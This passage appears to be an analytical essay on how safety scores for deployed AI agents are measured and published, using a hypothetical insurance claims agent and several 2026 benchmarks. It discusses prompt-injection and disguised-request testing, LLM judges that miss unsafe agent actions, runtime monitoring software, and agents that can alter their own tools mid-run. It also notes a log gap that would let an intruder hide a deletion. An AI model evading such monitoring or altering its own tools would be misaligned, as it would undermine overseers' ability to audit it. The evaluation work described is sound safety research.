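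| Scenarios from | Model | Fully safe, Singapore's environment | Fully safe, Korea's environment | Fully correct, Singapore's environment | Fully correct, Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Singapore | B | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Korea | A | 46.4% | 40.0% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Korea | B | 60.0% | 52.9% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
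| Korea | C | 36.5% | 38.0% | 65.4% | 50.0% |

On a combined measure, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe, Model B fell from 58.3% in Singapore's environment to 35.0% in Korea's on the same six scenarios. Baek and colleagues take such gaps as evidence of how hard it is to reproduce a score with independently built software. But nearly all of that fall comes from correctness. The shares of fully safe runs differ between the environments by only 1.5 to 7.5 points, and with 50 to 60 runs behind each figure, differences of that size can easily be chance. (Near 50%, the standard error of such a difference can be as large as 9.5 points.)

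The ranking was partly stable too. Model B had the most fully safe runs in both environments on both sets of scenarios. Models A and C changed places on Singapore's scenarios, and Model B went from being fully correct most often to least often on that set.

These results don't show that safety scores generally carry over from one environment to another. The two teams shared the scenarios, the criteria and the judge model, and these may matter most. Scores on some single tasks also differed more than the totals did. In a scenario where a pushy customer demands the names and prices of suppliers, Model A met 43.3% of the safety criteria in Singapore's environment and 58.3% in Korea's.

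The comparison is also harder when an agent fails to act. If an agent never sends an email, nobody can judge whether the email would have leaked anything, so the institutes marked such criteria as not applicable and excluded them from the safety percentages. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, this removed 2.5% of the safety criteria in one environment and 19.1% in the other. A vendor that publishes a rate of unsafe actions would also have to report how often its agent got far enough to do harm.

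### The mix of requests

The first premise also concerns what people ask the agent to do. Write wₖ for the share of requests of type k, and rₖ for the rate of unsafe actions among them. The overall rate is the weighted sum

R = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

Suppose the claims agent handles only payments and read-only requests, such as questions about the state of a claim. It acts unsafely in 0.1% of read-only requests and 2% of payments. At an insurer where 95% of requests are read-only and 5% are payments, R = (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 2%) = 0.195%. At another, where 60% are read-only and 40% are payments, R = (0.60 × 0.1%) + (0.40 × 2%) = 0.86%. The second insurer's rate is more than four times as high, although the agent is equally reliable at each task at both insurers.

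Overall rates can even rank two agents in the wrong order. A rival agent might be worse at both tasks, acting unsafely in 0.15% of read-only requests and 3% of payments. If 95% of its requests were read-only and 5% were payments, its overall rate would be about 0.29%, a third of the 0.86% that the better agent records at the second insurer.

If the vendor publishes the two rates separately, readers can weight them by their own share of each request type. An insurer that expects 20% of its requests to be payments would calculate (0.80 × 0.1%) + (0.20 × 2%) = 0.48%. The calculation is valid if readers would use the system the vendor tested and their requests of each type are as risky as the vendor's. Readers must also know their own shares, which a company that has not yet deployed an agent can only estimate.

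Each type may also be a mixture. Suppose 80% of payments go to an account already on file and 0.5% of those go wrong, while the other 20% go to a newly changed account and 8% of those go wrong. Together they give the 2% rate for payments. If half of an insurer's payments went to newly changed accounts, 4.25% of its payments would go wrong. With 60% read-only requests and 40% payments, its overall rate would be 1.76%, about double the 0.86% it had calculated. Finer categories would solve this, but they leave fewer cases in each and make it easier to identify a client from the figures.

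Reweighting cannot correct for rates that change with the setting. A second insurer might remove the approval rule for large payments, or attract more determined fraudsters. The shares can also affect the rates. If employees check these payments by hand and their share rises from 5% to 40%, there will be eight times as many to check, so each will probably get less attention and the 2% rate will rise. In such cases, the insurer would have to test the agent in its own setting.

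Small samples also make the prediction imprecise. In a quarter with 2,000 requests and a 95/5 mix, the vendor would see 100 payments, perhaps two of them unsafe. Two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so the second insurer's rate, predicted at 0.86%, could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, even if nothing else changed.

How much the mix of requests matters compared with the harness will vary. In Gringras's tests, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the harness explained 0.5%. Benchmarks are not types of customer request, but the result suggests that a vendor who describes its harness in detail but not what people asked may have left out the more important information.

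### Publishing the configuration with the score

The second premise does not hold for everyone outside the organisation, because some of them want to know about the deployment that was evaluated rather than predict another. A claimant whose file the agent handles works for neither the vendor nor the insurer, but is concerned with the rate of unsafe payments in that deployment. So are an insurer that already uses the agent and a regulator who asks whether it harms people. The local conditions are part of what they want to measure. The argument applies mainly to an insurer that is choosing an agent or a researcher who wants to rank models.

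Even these readers are misled only if they don't know what the score describes, so the third premise supports publishing the configuration and the mix of requests with the score. Stenstrom and colleagues draw the same lesson from their own definition, since they forbid combining results from different routes in one row but still publish the rows. They also point out that nobody outside the provider can control a closed model's route, precision and limits together, so there is no score for such a model alone. If dependence on a configuration were reason enough to withhold a score, almost no score for a closed model could be published.

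An insurer that cannot see the vendor's rate will probably fall back on a safety score from a model card, the document that a developer publishes about its model. Gringras notes that these scores come from direct calls to the model. Such a score describes the model without the claims agent's tools, permissions or approval rules. A rate from one real deployment, reported with its conditions, is likely to be a better guide.

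Disclosing the configuration lets readers see that their setting differs, but not what their score would be. Even with good descriptions of both harnesses, nobody could have worked out Sonnet 4.6's 0.458 under Hermes from its 0.62 under another harness, because there is no formula for converting scores between harnesses. Some details are also sensitive. Gertler and colleagues accept that vendors may regard a description of the harness as proprietary, though they think a public version need not contain source code or private prompts. A vendor could state that a person approves large payments but withhold the limit. Several reporting formats already list settings of this kind.

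Publishing the evaluation method makes a score somewhat less dependent on its deployment context. If Gringras had detected refusals by keyword instead of with an LLM judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. A reader who knows the grading rule can allow for such problems. A vendor that releases only its method has already supplied this part of the context, so it has less reason to fear that readers will misunderstand the score.

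A score that is useless for comparing vendors can still show whether one system is getting better or worse. The vendor's rates for two successive quarters mostly reflect the same tools, clients and counting methods, while a rival's rate reflects different ones. The mix of requests may still change between quarters. If payments grow from 5% to 10% of requests, the overall rate rises from 0.195% to 0.29% even though the agent behaves the same way. The vendor can remove that effect by weighting each later quarter's rate for each type of request by that type's share in the first quarter.

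Changes to the system are less of a problem here than in a comparison between vendors. If the vendor replaces the model and the rate for payments doubles, clients will want to know, even though the score now describes a different system. They also need to know when the model changed and what else changed with it. Gertler and colleagues warn that some agents can alter their own tools and settings during a run, so a description written at release may no longer match the system that produced the score. The number of events also matters, because a rise from four unsafe actions to eight in 2,000 requests could easily be chance, while a rise from 390 to 780 in 200,000 could not.

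The argument from setting is most convincing when applied to a single figure, published without context, that readers are likely to compare with others. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite score over the four benchmarks at 0.251, on a scale where 1 is perfect, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to prove such composites worthless, but a score with such uncertain reliability is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. If the vendor can reveal neither its configuration nor its mix of requests, a prospective client would learn very little from a headline rate of 0.195%, and printing it in a sales brochure might well do harm. The vendor could then reasonably withhold the rate, provided it does not quote it privately to prospective clients.

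## What a reader can and cannot learn from a method without scores

Suppose the claims vendor withholds its rate of unsafe actions and publishes only its evaluation method. The document explains how the vendor writes hostile emails, which payments count as unauthorised, what instructions the LLM judge receives and how many times each case runs. An engineer at another company could use much of this, but a claimant would learn almost nothing about whether the agent is likely to pay the wrong person. The value of the release also depends on whether the vendor has shown that the method works.

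### The case for publishing the method alone

The argument in favour is fairly simple:

1. Readers can find faults in a written procedure without seeing its results.
2. Other teams can rebuild the procedure and run it on their own agents.
3. Those teams learn more from testing their own agents than from the vendor's score.
4. A method therefore has value without scores.

Readers can find faults in a test by reading its instructions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI safety institutes and other public offices tested agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. An LLM judge read each trace and classified the task as malicious, harmless, or harmless with a hostile instruction hidden in the material, then described what the agent had done. The French institute pointed out that the judge didn't need to classify the task, because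 the testers already knew which kind they had set. It rewrote the judge's instructions, added a question about failed tool calls and tried the new version on a different model. The French team was part of the exercise, but an outsider with a copy of the original instructions could have found the same flaw.

Readers can also object to what a method proposes to measure. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) presents a design for software that checks an agent's actions while it works, and a plan for evaluating such software. One measure in the plan is "mediation coverage", the share of seven points in the agent's work at which the software can intervene. Software that can intervene only at the point just before the agent changes something scores 1/7. For the claims agent, that one point may matter more than the other six together,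 because the software can still stop a fraudulent payment there.

Another of Tallam's measures is the fraction of intended uses that a company can put into production under its compliance rules. Tallam assumes that no regulated company would deploy an agent without governance software. An agent without it therefore gets a value near zero, and the software is almost bound to look useful. A reader can raise either objection without seeing any scores.

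A team needs more than a summary to rebuild a method. Stenstrom and colleagues publish the weights behind their scores. In their tool-use tasks, the sequence of tool calls is worth 40 points, the final state of the system 20, and the outcome, the number of actions, recovery from errors and the evidence 10 each. A team could apply those weights to its own tasks, or argue that 20 points is too few when the final state is a payment to a stranger. Readers could do neither if the paper had said only that it scores tool use, outcomes and evidence.

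Because scores depend so strongly on the system under test, teams learn more from testing their own agents than from reading another system's scores. But this applies only to readers who have an agent to test. The claimant, the regulator and an insurer that already uses the vendor's agent are asking about one particular deployment. They can learn from the method what the vendor looked for, but not what it found. If the method has no test for letters that reveal too much, for example, the insurer knows to ask about them. The argument therefore supports the view that a method without scores is useful to other testers, but not that it can replace a score for the people the agent affects.

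### The case against

Critics of method-only release can reply as follows:

1. Only a run can show whether a method finds real failures.
2. A method-only release contains no evidence from a run.
3. Readers will still take the publication as a sign that the product is safe.
4. Publishing the method alone can therefore leave readers worse informed than silence would.

The claim about runs is mostly right, and IB2, the business benchmark by Stenstrom and colleagues, provides two illustrations. Before IB2 sends any tasks to a model, it runs ten checks on the provider's service. The procedure can accept the service, reject it or return "partial coverage", which means that the service can handle everything except scanned, image-only documents. But partial coverage can never occur in the published version, because it requires a failure that affects only scanned documents, and the only check on images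 also covers charts. When the researchers audited DeepInfra's service, it failed exactly that check, and the procedure rejected it outright. They concede that their paper gives no empirical support for this part of the method.

A careful reader could have found that fault in the published table of checks. The other gap, a missing check on output, was much harder to find by reading. IB2 requires answers in strict JSON, a format that other software can process, with no surrounding text. One of the ten checks confirmed that a system could do this in an ordinary reply, but none confirmed it after long reasoning. A system built from two GLM models passed all ten checks and then broke the format in 24 responses, 23 of which wrapped valid JSON in prose. On the tool-use tasks, 17 of its 18 answers had this fault, and it scored 5 out of 100.

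A reader might have suggested the missing check, but could hardly have known how much it would matter. The vendor could make a similar mistake if it confirmed that its agent refuses a forged email in a short exchange but never tested the agent with one after fifty steps of work.

Both gaps come from a capability benchmark, but the joint exercise had similar problems in a safety test. Its imitation of a GitHub search tool rejected a common form of search that works in the real tool, so agents that used that form failed. Some agents copied a hidden hostile instruction as if it were ordinary text. They would presumably pass because the attack had no effect, even though they had not resisted it. About 30% of attempts at the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures, and a reader of the test plan would have had little reason to expect a rate that high.

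Scores can also show which choices in a method matter. Stenstrom and colleagues count a failed response against the system. When they recalculated the results using only valid responses, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from fifth place (78.65) to first (90.10). They also labelled 93.8% of their tasks "Expert" or "Frontier", yet four of the seven task groups were too easy to separate the leading systems. They now treat the labels as unvalidated, but readers without the scores would probably have believed them.

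### How IB2 defends its sealed tasks

Stenstrom and colleagues call the procedure their contribution and keep the tasks private. They acknowledge that readers cannot falsify results from private tasks, and say that publishing the protocol changes the scope of that objection "rather than its force". A reader who distrusts the tasks still has good reason to distrust the eleven published scores, but can adopt the procedure, or show that it is faulty, without relying on those scores.

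This defence seems right, and it is more modest than the slogan that the procedure is the artifact. It also depends on someone running the procedure elsewhere. The researchers say the natural next step is to apply the procedure to another group's public tasks, which would show whether it works outside the company that wrote it.

All eleven scores are for systems from outside Iterate.ai, the company whose staff wrote the paper. Iterate.ai sells business AI, so it has an interest in how the comparison looks. It built the benchmark, IB2, as an internal release gate, a test for deciding whether a product is ready to launch, but the paper contains no internal results. IB2 is therefore a benchmark with public scores and private data for the outside systems, and amounts to a method-only release for Iterate's own products.

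Much of the testing of the method also came from running it on the outside systems, which revealed the missing output check and the unreliable difficulty labels. The claims vendor could likewise run its evaluation on agents built from public models and report what went wrong with the evaluation, while keeping its own rate private. A method-only release therefore lacks evidence from a run only if it leaves out this kind of trial.

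### When a framework makes a product look better

The remaining worry is that the document will work as an advertisement. *A Framework for Evaluating Goal-Based AI Agents*, a 2026 white paper from the business-automation company Automation Anywhere, shows how this can happen, although its method contains at least one good idea. The company scores both the result and how the agent reached it, and calls a correct result reached by guessing or skipping safety checks a "scrappy win". It would be a scrappy win if the claims agent paid the right person without verifying anyone's identity, and checking only the ledger would not reveal the skipped step.

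The numbers that support the method are much harder to assess. The white paper reports that the company's tool for grading routes scored 0.86 on an in-house dataset, against 0.73 for a competitor's, but it doesn't define the scale or give the number of cases. It also reports 93% accuracy on Tau-bench and treats a top score on the related Tau2-bench as confirmation that the company's other grader recognises correct outcomes. Both are public tests for conversational agents, and the white paper doesn't explain how they can be used to test a grader. It nevertheless concludes that the framework is "a rigorous foundation for building trusted autonomous systems".

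The company publishes some results for outside models along with its method. For example, 22.0% of GPT-4o-mini's runs were scrappy wins, compared with 13.6% of GPT-4.1's. But it gives no rate of unsafe actions for the agents its customers use. A buyer could easily conclude that the company's agents are safe because its testing method is careful.

Readers may take a published method as evidence that the product is safe, although it is unknown how many buyers do. A vendor can reduce this risk with little effort by stating in the document whether it has run the tests on its own product and that the method alone does not show how the product performed. Readers who accept that statement are better informed than they would be if the vendor published nothing.

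### Why a method needs the judge's error rates

If an LLM judge grades the traces, the rate it reports can be far from the true one. Let p be the true share of sessions with an unsafe action, s the share of unsafe sessions that the judge catches, and f the share of safe sessions that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports the rate

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 1% of the claims agent's sessions are unsafe, and the judge flags 80% of unsafe sessions and 2% of safe ones. Of 10,000 sessions, it flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. The reported rate is then 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 71% of the flags are false.

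Somebody who knows both error rates can work backwards:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here the correction gives (2.78% − 2%) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if the judge is more likely to flag unsafe sessions than safe ones and its error rates are the same in the real sessions as in the cases used to measure them.

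When unsafe actions are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on how often the judge flags safe sessions. If it flags 2.5% of them, a reported rate of 2.78% corresponds to a true rate of 0.36%. If it flags 1.5%, the true rate is about 1.6%, more than four times as high. To measure a 2% false-flag rate to within half a percentage point, the vendor would need people to check about 3,000 safe sessions. The share of unsafe sessions that the judge catches matters less. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would rise from 1% to about 1.15%.

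False flags can also hide an improvement. If the vendor halved the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.78% to 2.39%. An engineer who adopted the published method without knowing the judge's error rates might conclude that a successful fix had done little.

### How often judges disagree with people

The joint exercise provides some of the most relevant evidence, because its judges assessed the safety of agents' traces. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, two other models judged the traces, and human annotators then graded the same traces. Seah and colleagues define the discrepancy rate as the share of tasks on which the judge and the human disagreed about pass or fail, excluding tasks the human could not decide.

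*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the two LLM judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, averaged across languages. In single languages, the rates ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. The developer of the judge that disagreed more often claims support only for English. UK AISI concludes that LLM judges cannot yet reliably replace people in assessing what agents do.

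The judges were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than people on the tasks in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People failed the agent for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task. One judge identified that an agent had started such a task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

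These figures come from a single run of each combination of model and language. Human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a trace was harmful or a task was malicious, so some of the discrepancy probably reflects their uncertainty. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless task, so a "fail" did not always mean an unsafe action.

A reader cannot use the discrepancy rate in the correction formula, because it combines missed failures with false flags. Suppose half the cases in a test are unsafe. A judge that catches 60% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flags 6% of the safe ones disagrees with people 23% of the time. So does a judge that catches 94% and wrongly flags 40%. In a deployment where 1% of sessions are unsafe, the first judge would flag about 6.5% of sessions and the second about 40.5%. A judge that never flagged anything would disagree with people on only 1% of those sessions,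 but it would miss every unsafe one. A description of the method therefore has to include both error rates.

A second LLM judge is a poor substitute for human grades because two judges can agree with each other while both differ from people. In the office benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, the main judge's ranking of visual outputs bore little relation to people's (the correlation of −0.26 mentioned earlier), and its average score was 0.492, compared with 0.666 from people. But another model's grades for visual outputs from the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.866 with the main judge's.

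The comparison between the models covered 1,428 cases, but the human comparison covered only 24, so the contrast is suggestive at best. The grades also measure quality in a capability benchmark, and a rank correlation doesn't give either of the error rates that a safety method needs. Still, if a vendor reported only how well its LLM judges agreed with one another, readers would have little reason to trust those judges.

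### Method-only releases so far

Tallam proposes an architecture and invites others to run a study that nobody has yet done. The plan includes four measures of safety, four of usefulness and three of how easy the software is to operate, and it lists existing kinds of defence for comparison. The paper reports no measurements of a deployed system, so it could look like a safety evaluation with missing results, but Tallam is not withholding any.

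Tallam tested the core of the software on simulated cases. One set of tests covered delegation, in which an agent hands part of its authority to another. The software worked out the permitted authority correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on authority that an agent did not have. The average decision took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds.

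These results show that the core follows its own rules, but not how many real attacks it would stop, because Tallam simulated both the agent and the systems around it. The plan includes a suitable measure, the share of a set of attacks that the software prevents, but the paper gives no value for it beyond a replay of a few representative attacks. Readers can use the plan, but the perfect scores aren't evidence about a deployment.

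A practitioner framework of twelve metrics reportedly draws on much more experience, from over 100 deployments in fields such as banking and healthcare. This account comes from gentic.news' *12-Metric Agent Eval Framework From 100+ Deployments Hits Production*, an AI-generated summary that attributes the framework to a post on Towards Data Science, a site for articles by data practitioners. The author treats the companies' names and the distribution of their results as proprietary. Under the framework's targets, agents should complete over 85% of tasks without human help, at a median cost of $0.12 per task. Without the distribution, readers cannot tell whether most of the deployments met those targets or almost none did.

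The second-hand accounts disagree about what the framework contains, so neither is a safe guide to the original. gentic.news lists five categories: task success, cost, latency, tool use and safety. *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an anonymous repost that also credits Towards Data Science, lists four: retrieval, generation, agent behaviour and production health.

If the gentic.news summary is accurate, readers can criticise the framework even without scores. For customer-support agents, it gives cost and speed twice the weight of task success, so a cheaper, faster agent could outrank one that completes more tasks. Its safety metrics include the refusal of out-of-scope requests and the number of hallucinations per 100 tasks, but neither would count a payment to the wrong account.

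The claim of 100 deployments adds authority but very little information, because readers do not know how the author chose them or what happened in them. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, report that their evidence comes from interviews for 20 case studies and a survey of practitioners across 26 domains.

Amazon's account of testing its shopping and customer-service agents is still the clearest example of a company that ran tests and published the method without the scores, but most of its metrics measure service quality. In none of these examples did a company clearly run a safety test on a deployed agent and then describe the test without results. This does not show that such releases are rare. A company that keeps a safety result private may well keep the method private too.

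### The least a method should show

A vendor can answer much of the case against releasing a method without scores by testing the method. At a minimum, it should plant known failures, measure the judge's errors and run the whole procedure on public or synthetic items.

To test the method on planted failures, the vendor would write synthetic traces that contain an unauthorised payment or a leaked medical report, mix them with safe ones and count how many the method catches. If the method catches all 20 planted failures, the vendor can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of failures of that kind. To claim a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the vendor would need the method to catch 59 out of 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

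Tallam's test of a tamper-evident log is a good model for reporting what a method misses. In each of 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted one record at random to see whether the log would reveal the deletion. The basic version detected 88.2% of deletions. It missed a deletion only when the deleted record was the last in the log, because no later record referred to it. After Tallam added a periodic confirmation of where the log ended, the software detected every deletion. A reader given only the 88.2% figure could have assumed the misses were random, but an intruder could have avoided detection every time by deleting the last record. A vendor should therefore publish the kinds of failure its method missed as well as the percentage it detected.

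The vendor can plant only failures it has thought of, and planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. The resulting detection rate is probably best read as an upper limit.

The vendor can use the planted failures to measure the share of unsafe cases the judge catches, and human checks of safe sessions to measure the share it wrongly flags. A small vendor may not be able to afford 3,000 checks, but it can publish how many it did and the resulting range. If the agent works in several languages, the vendor should report the judge's errors for each, since one judge's discrepancy rate in the joint exercise was more than twice as high in its worst language as in its best. Publishing these percentages reveals nothing about a claimant or how often the vendor's agent acts unsafely.

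The full trial is needed because each part of a method can work separately while the whole fails, as happened with the broken search tool and IB2's impossible outcome. The trial can use public material. Tallam recommends AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in settings such as email and online banking, and the joint exercise took 13 of its fraud tasks from AgentDojo. An agent might score higher on such well-known tasks because it saw them in training. That matters less when the aim is to find faults in the method, although an agent that already knew every attack would produce no failures for the method to detect.

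Readers can use synthetic items to check whether the scoring works as described. Stenstrom and colleagues wrote seven invented cases, one for each group of tasks, and gave four of them deliberately imperfect answers, with scores from 45 to 85. Anyone who rebuilds the scorer can check whether it awards the same partial credit. The researchers say these cases don't validate the difficulty or quality of the private tasks.

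The vendor can do all of this with invented or public material, so client confidentiality does not explain why a published method lacks any such evidence.

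## What authors release in place of deployment data

An organisation that keeps its deployment data private can release substitutes such as invented cases, masked excerpts, scoring software or access for a few approved researchers. Each lets outsiders verify different things. They can repeat the procedure on other material if it is described in enough detail, and they can run the scoring code on an answer to see whether the score is sensible. Checking a single grade requires the trace or document that received it. Checking the headline number usually requires the whole test, so a vendor could publish flawless scoring code and still misreport its rate of unsafe actions.

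Most of the examples below are capability benchmarks. Three concern safety or security, but none of the three describes how an agent behaved in a live business. The choices about what to release also apply to a safety test of a deployed agent, but the scores do not.

### How workplace sessions became 852 tests

Zhong and colleagues built the EnterpriseClawBench benchmark from requests that employees of one AI startup made to an agent between March and May 2026. The employees wrote to the agent in private or group chats, uploaded files and received finished documents. The researchers' software split and merged these conversations into 5,291 candidate tasks, then removed those that another agent could not fairly attempt.

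The first filter rejects requests of fewer than ten characters, including one that was only a question mark. The software then looks for the files each task needs. One employee had asked the agent to assess a recorded conversation, but the software could not recover the transcript. Keeping that task would have penalised agents for a missing file.

Despite its name, the redaction step tries to restore links and file paths that were already blanked out in the stored sessions, so that the task will work. It accepts a restored link only if the surrounding words match exactly one link to the same site in the raw session, or if the session contains only one public link to that site. Otherwise, it rejects the task. The finished tasks can therefore contain details that the stored sessions had hidden, which makes the tasks even harder to release.

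The software also rejects tasks that depend on web pages it cannot access and requests whose purpose it cannot determine. In one such request, an employee told the agent to "automatically deliver" something, and even the original agent had to ask what that meant.

The software rewrites each surviving request as a single prompt. One employee's request for a daily project report came with about 4,800 characters of chat and quoted messages. It became a prompt of about 1,900 characters that listed the files and included the previous day's report as a template. The software then labels the task by job role and expected file type, and writes two kinds of grading criteria. Hard rules check, for example, whether the file opens and has the right format, while an LLM judge uses a rubric to assess quality. In one spreadsheet task, accuracy counts for 30% of the grade, coherence for 10%, and fit with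 the instructions, coverage and usefulness for 20% each. An agent scored 0.66 on this task after checking revenue and costs but leaving out the cash-flow analysis the employee had requested.

In a final trial run, the software confirms that it can upload the inputs, run an agent, download the output and send it to the right judge. The 852 remaining tasks were 16% of the candidates, and the researchers audited 120 of them by hand.

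### Which of its claims an outsider can check

The paper gives a masked example for each filter, so readers can follow the procedure and object to it. Another company could build something similar from its own sessions, but it would have to write its own instructions for the steps that need judgement, such as deciding whether a request is clear enough.

A reader can check that the published averages are consistent with one another, but not that 5,291 candidates existed, that the filters worked as described, or that the best system's score of 0.663 is correct. Even in the spreadsheet example, a reader can see that the agent omitted the cash flow but not whether its totals were right, because the figures are masked.

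Sonnet 4.6 with the DeepAgents harness scored between 0.62 and 0.64 on the 120 audited tasks but 0.749 on all 852. Zhong and colleagues reasonably use the larger run to show that the broad ranking of models holds. But the audited tasks may be harder, or the automatically written rubrics may be more lenient where nobody checked them, and an outsider without the tasks cannot tell which explanation is right. If the claims vendor reported unsafe actions in 1% of all its test claims but 3% of those a person had audited, an insurer would want to know why.

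### Public software, private cases

*Open Security Benchmark* lets a company run public test software on its own private cases. The benchmark measures how well an agent answers questions about a company's security, such as which former employees can still log in to its cloud systems. The agent has one tool that lists the tables and columns in a database and another that runs queries on a disposable copy. A reviewer can use the trace to compare the agent's answer with what its queries returned.

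The software is open source, so anyone can inspect the procedure and the scoring code. The developers also plan to publish databases of invented companies, which they describe as "in preparation". Only the company can check a score it obtained from its own records. If the claims vendor gave each insurer a similar kit, the insurer could check individual grades against its own claim files instead of relying on the vendor.

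Under the framework, scores are comparable only if the same LLM judges produced them. A company that switches to a judge on its own machines to protect its data can therefore no longer compare its score directly with the public ones.

### Restricted originals

Some researchers withhold test material because it is dangerous rather than confidential. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) measured how much hazardous biological detail five AI systems gave away when a request was disguised, for example as part of a scholarly document. They combined 24 scenarios with four kinds of disguise and five wordings of each to make 480 prompts. They plan to publish the grading scale, the code and templates with placeholders in place of the dangerous details. Researchers who need the originals may be able to apply for them.

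A template with placeholders shows how a question was framed but omits the question's specific content. An outside reader who fills in the blanks creates a new test, so a different score on it would not contradict the published one.

Response labels can still be useful when the responses are withheld. Zhu and colleagues say they can release the label for each response and a record of which requests the provider blocked, separately from the responses. GPT-5.6-Sol gave detailed or complete hazardous information in 103 of 480 cases, or 21.5%, with 93 blocked requests counted as safe. A reader who thinks blocked requests should be excluded can recalculate the rate as 103/387, or 26.6%.

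Labels also need to show which cases are related. Claude Sonnet 5 gave such information in 9.2% of 480 cases, with a 95% interval of 3.1% to 16.7% after the researchers allowed for each scenario supplying 20 closely related prompts. A reader without the scenario labels would treat the prompts as independent and calculate an interval of about 6.6% to 11.8%, which is less than half as wide. The claims vendor has a harder version of this problem, because its sessions are grouped by insurer and labelling the groups would reveal each insurer's rate.

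In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) plan to restrict access to the workbooks behind their benchmark but publish their grading records. The benchmark, GAUGE, tests whether agents can build a financial model of a company. It draws on 1,001 valuation workbooks that analysts made for commercial work and that the researchers licensed from a data provider. The researchers plan to publish 56 grading criteria, the scoring code, the LLM judge's instructions and all five of the judge's votes on each criterion it assessed. Researchers who sign an agreement will be able to get de-identified workbooks for the current tasks and for training. About 600 more will stay private for future versions of the test. The current version of the paper does not link to these materials, but the researchers say a later version will.

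With those records, outsiders could recalculate the scores under different rules. For example, GAUGE caps the score of any workbook with a basic structural fault. One workbook met 96% of the criteria but scored 40 instead of 60 because its balance sheet was out of balance in all five forecast years. When Lu and colleagues removed the caps, 11 of the 276 pairwise rankings of agents changed. The claims vendor would need a similar rule, since a polite letter should not make up for an unauthorised payment. Outsiders could then test how much that rule affects the results. To decide whether a particular vote was right, they would still need the workbook that the judge saw.

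De-identification also had to cover more than the visible text. Of the 199 workbooks prepared for release, 180 needed identifying material removed, and 169 contained file paths that identified an analyst. A vendor that deletes the names from a claim letter could easily leave the adjuster's name in the file's metadata.

### Releasing nearly everything

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from public material for *Malicious SkillBench*, so they could release far more than researchers who use private deployment data. They collected 9,740 "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities, and tested how well software detects the malicious ones. They publish the exact text of 9,735 skills and sanitised versions of the other five, which contain login credentials or similar secrets. Using the sanitised versions could change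 the accuracy of a scanner with fixed settings by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Besides the text, the release includes labels, sources, test assignments and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Someone who obtains a file elsewhere can use the released hash to confirm that it matches the original, but cannot rebuild the file from the hash. Hashes also reveal duplicates. The 8,414 malicious records that the researchers collected contained only 7,562 distinct texts. After removing formatting differences, the researchers found 34 skills labeled both malicious and benign.

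The claims vendor could publish hashes of its test files, but not of short items such as account numbers. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can hash them all and find the match. Whoever hashes the files should first add a secret random string to each, in case somebody can guess the contents.

Labels and hashes cannot replace the material they describe. Two of the 13 sources Wang and colleagues used had published information about malicious skills but not the skills themselves, so the team relied on the original researchers for copies of 236 skills.

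*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) builds its tasks without user data. Its developers studied the mix of requests that users make, then wrote tasks with a similar mix from public code changes, known security flaws and business scenarios. They release the tasks, test environments, scoring code and reference solutions, so anyone can rerun the tasks. Model developers can also train on public tasks, so the team plans to issue new versions as the tasks become more widely exposed.

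However, outsiders cannot check whether the tasks resemble real use. The developers matched them to internal categories of user requests, which the list of released components does not include. EnterpriseClawBench takes its tasks from real requests, but outsiders cannot rerun them.

The table compares what a stranger can verify under each design.

| Release | Procedure | Scoring code | A single grade | Headline number |
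|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, through masked examples | Described, with a sample rubric | Only one masked example in full | No |
| *Open Security Benchmark*, with private cases | Yes | Yes | Only the company that owns the data | Only the company that owns the data |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, with dangerous details removed | Planned | Mostly for harmless answers | Recalculation from labels, if released |
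| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Planned | Votes planned, workbooks by agreement | Recalculation from records, once released |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | For all but five skills | Almost exactly |
| *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* | Yes, except the match to real use | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running the tasks again |

### When only part of a score can be checked

A headline number can also combine public and private cases. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns the plan for a medical study into queries on hospital records. One part of the benchmark uses 90 study tasks to measure whether the agent can find the right tables in a catalogue of 1,024. Of these tasks, 55 come from published papers, which outsiders can look up, and 35 come from internal requests that investigators submitted at Mayo Clinic.

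Suppose the researchers release the 55 tasks based on papers, withhold the other 35 and report an overall score of 80%. (The scores in this example are invented.) An outside researcher reruns the public tasks and gets 84%. For the overall score to be right, the private tasks must have averaged about 74%, but the outside researcher cannot check this. The public result alone is consistent with any overall score from 51% to 90%.

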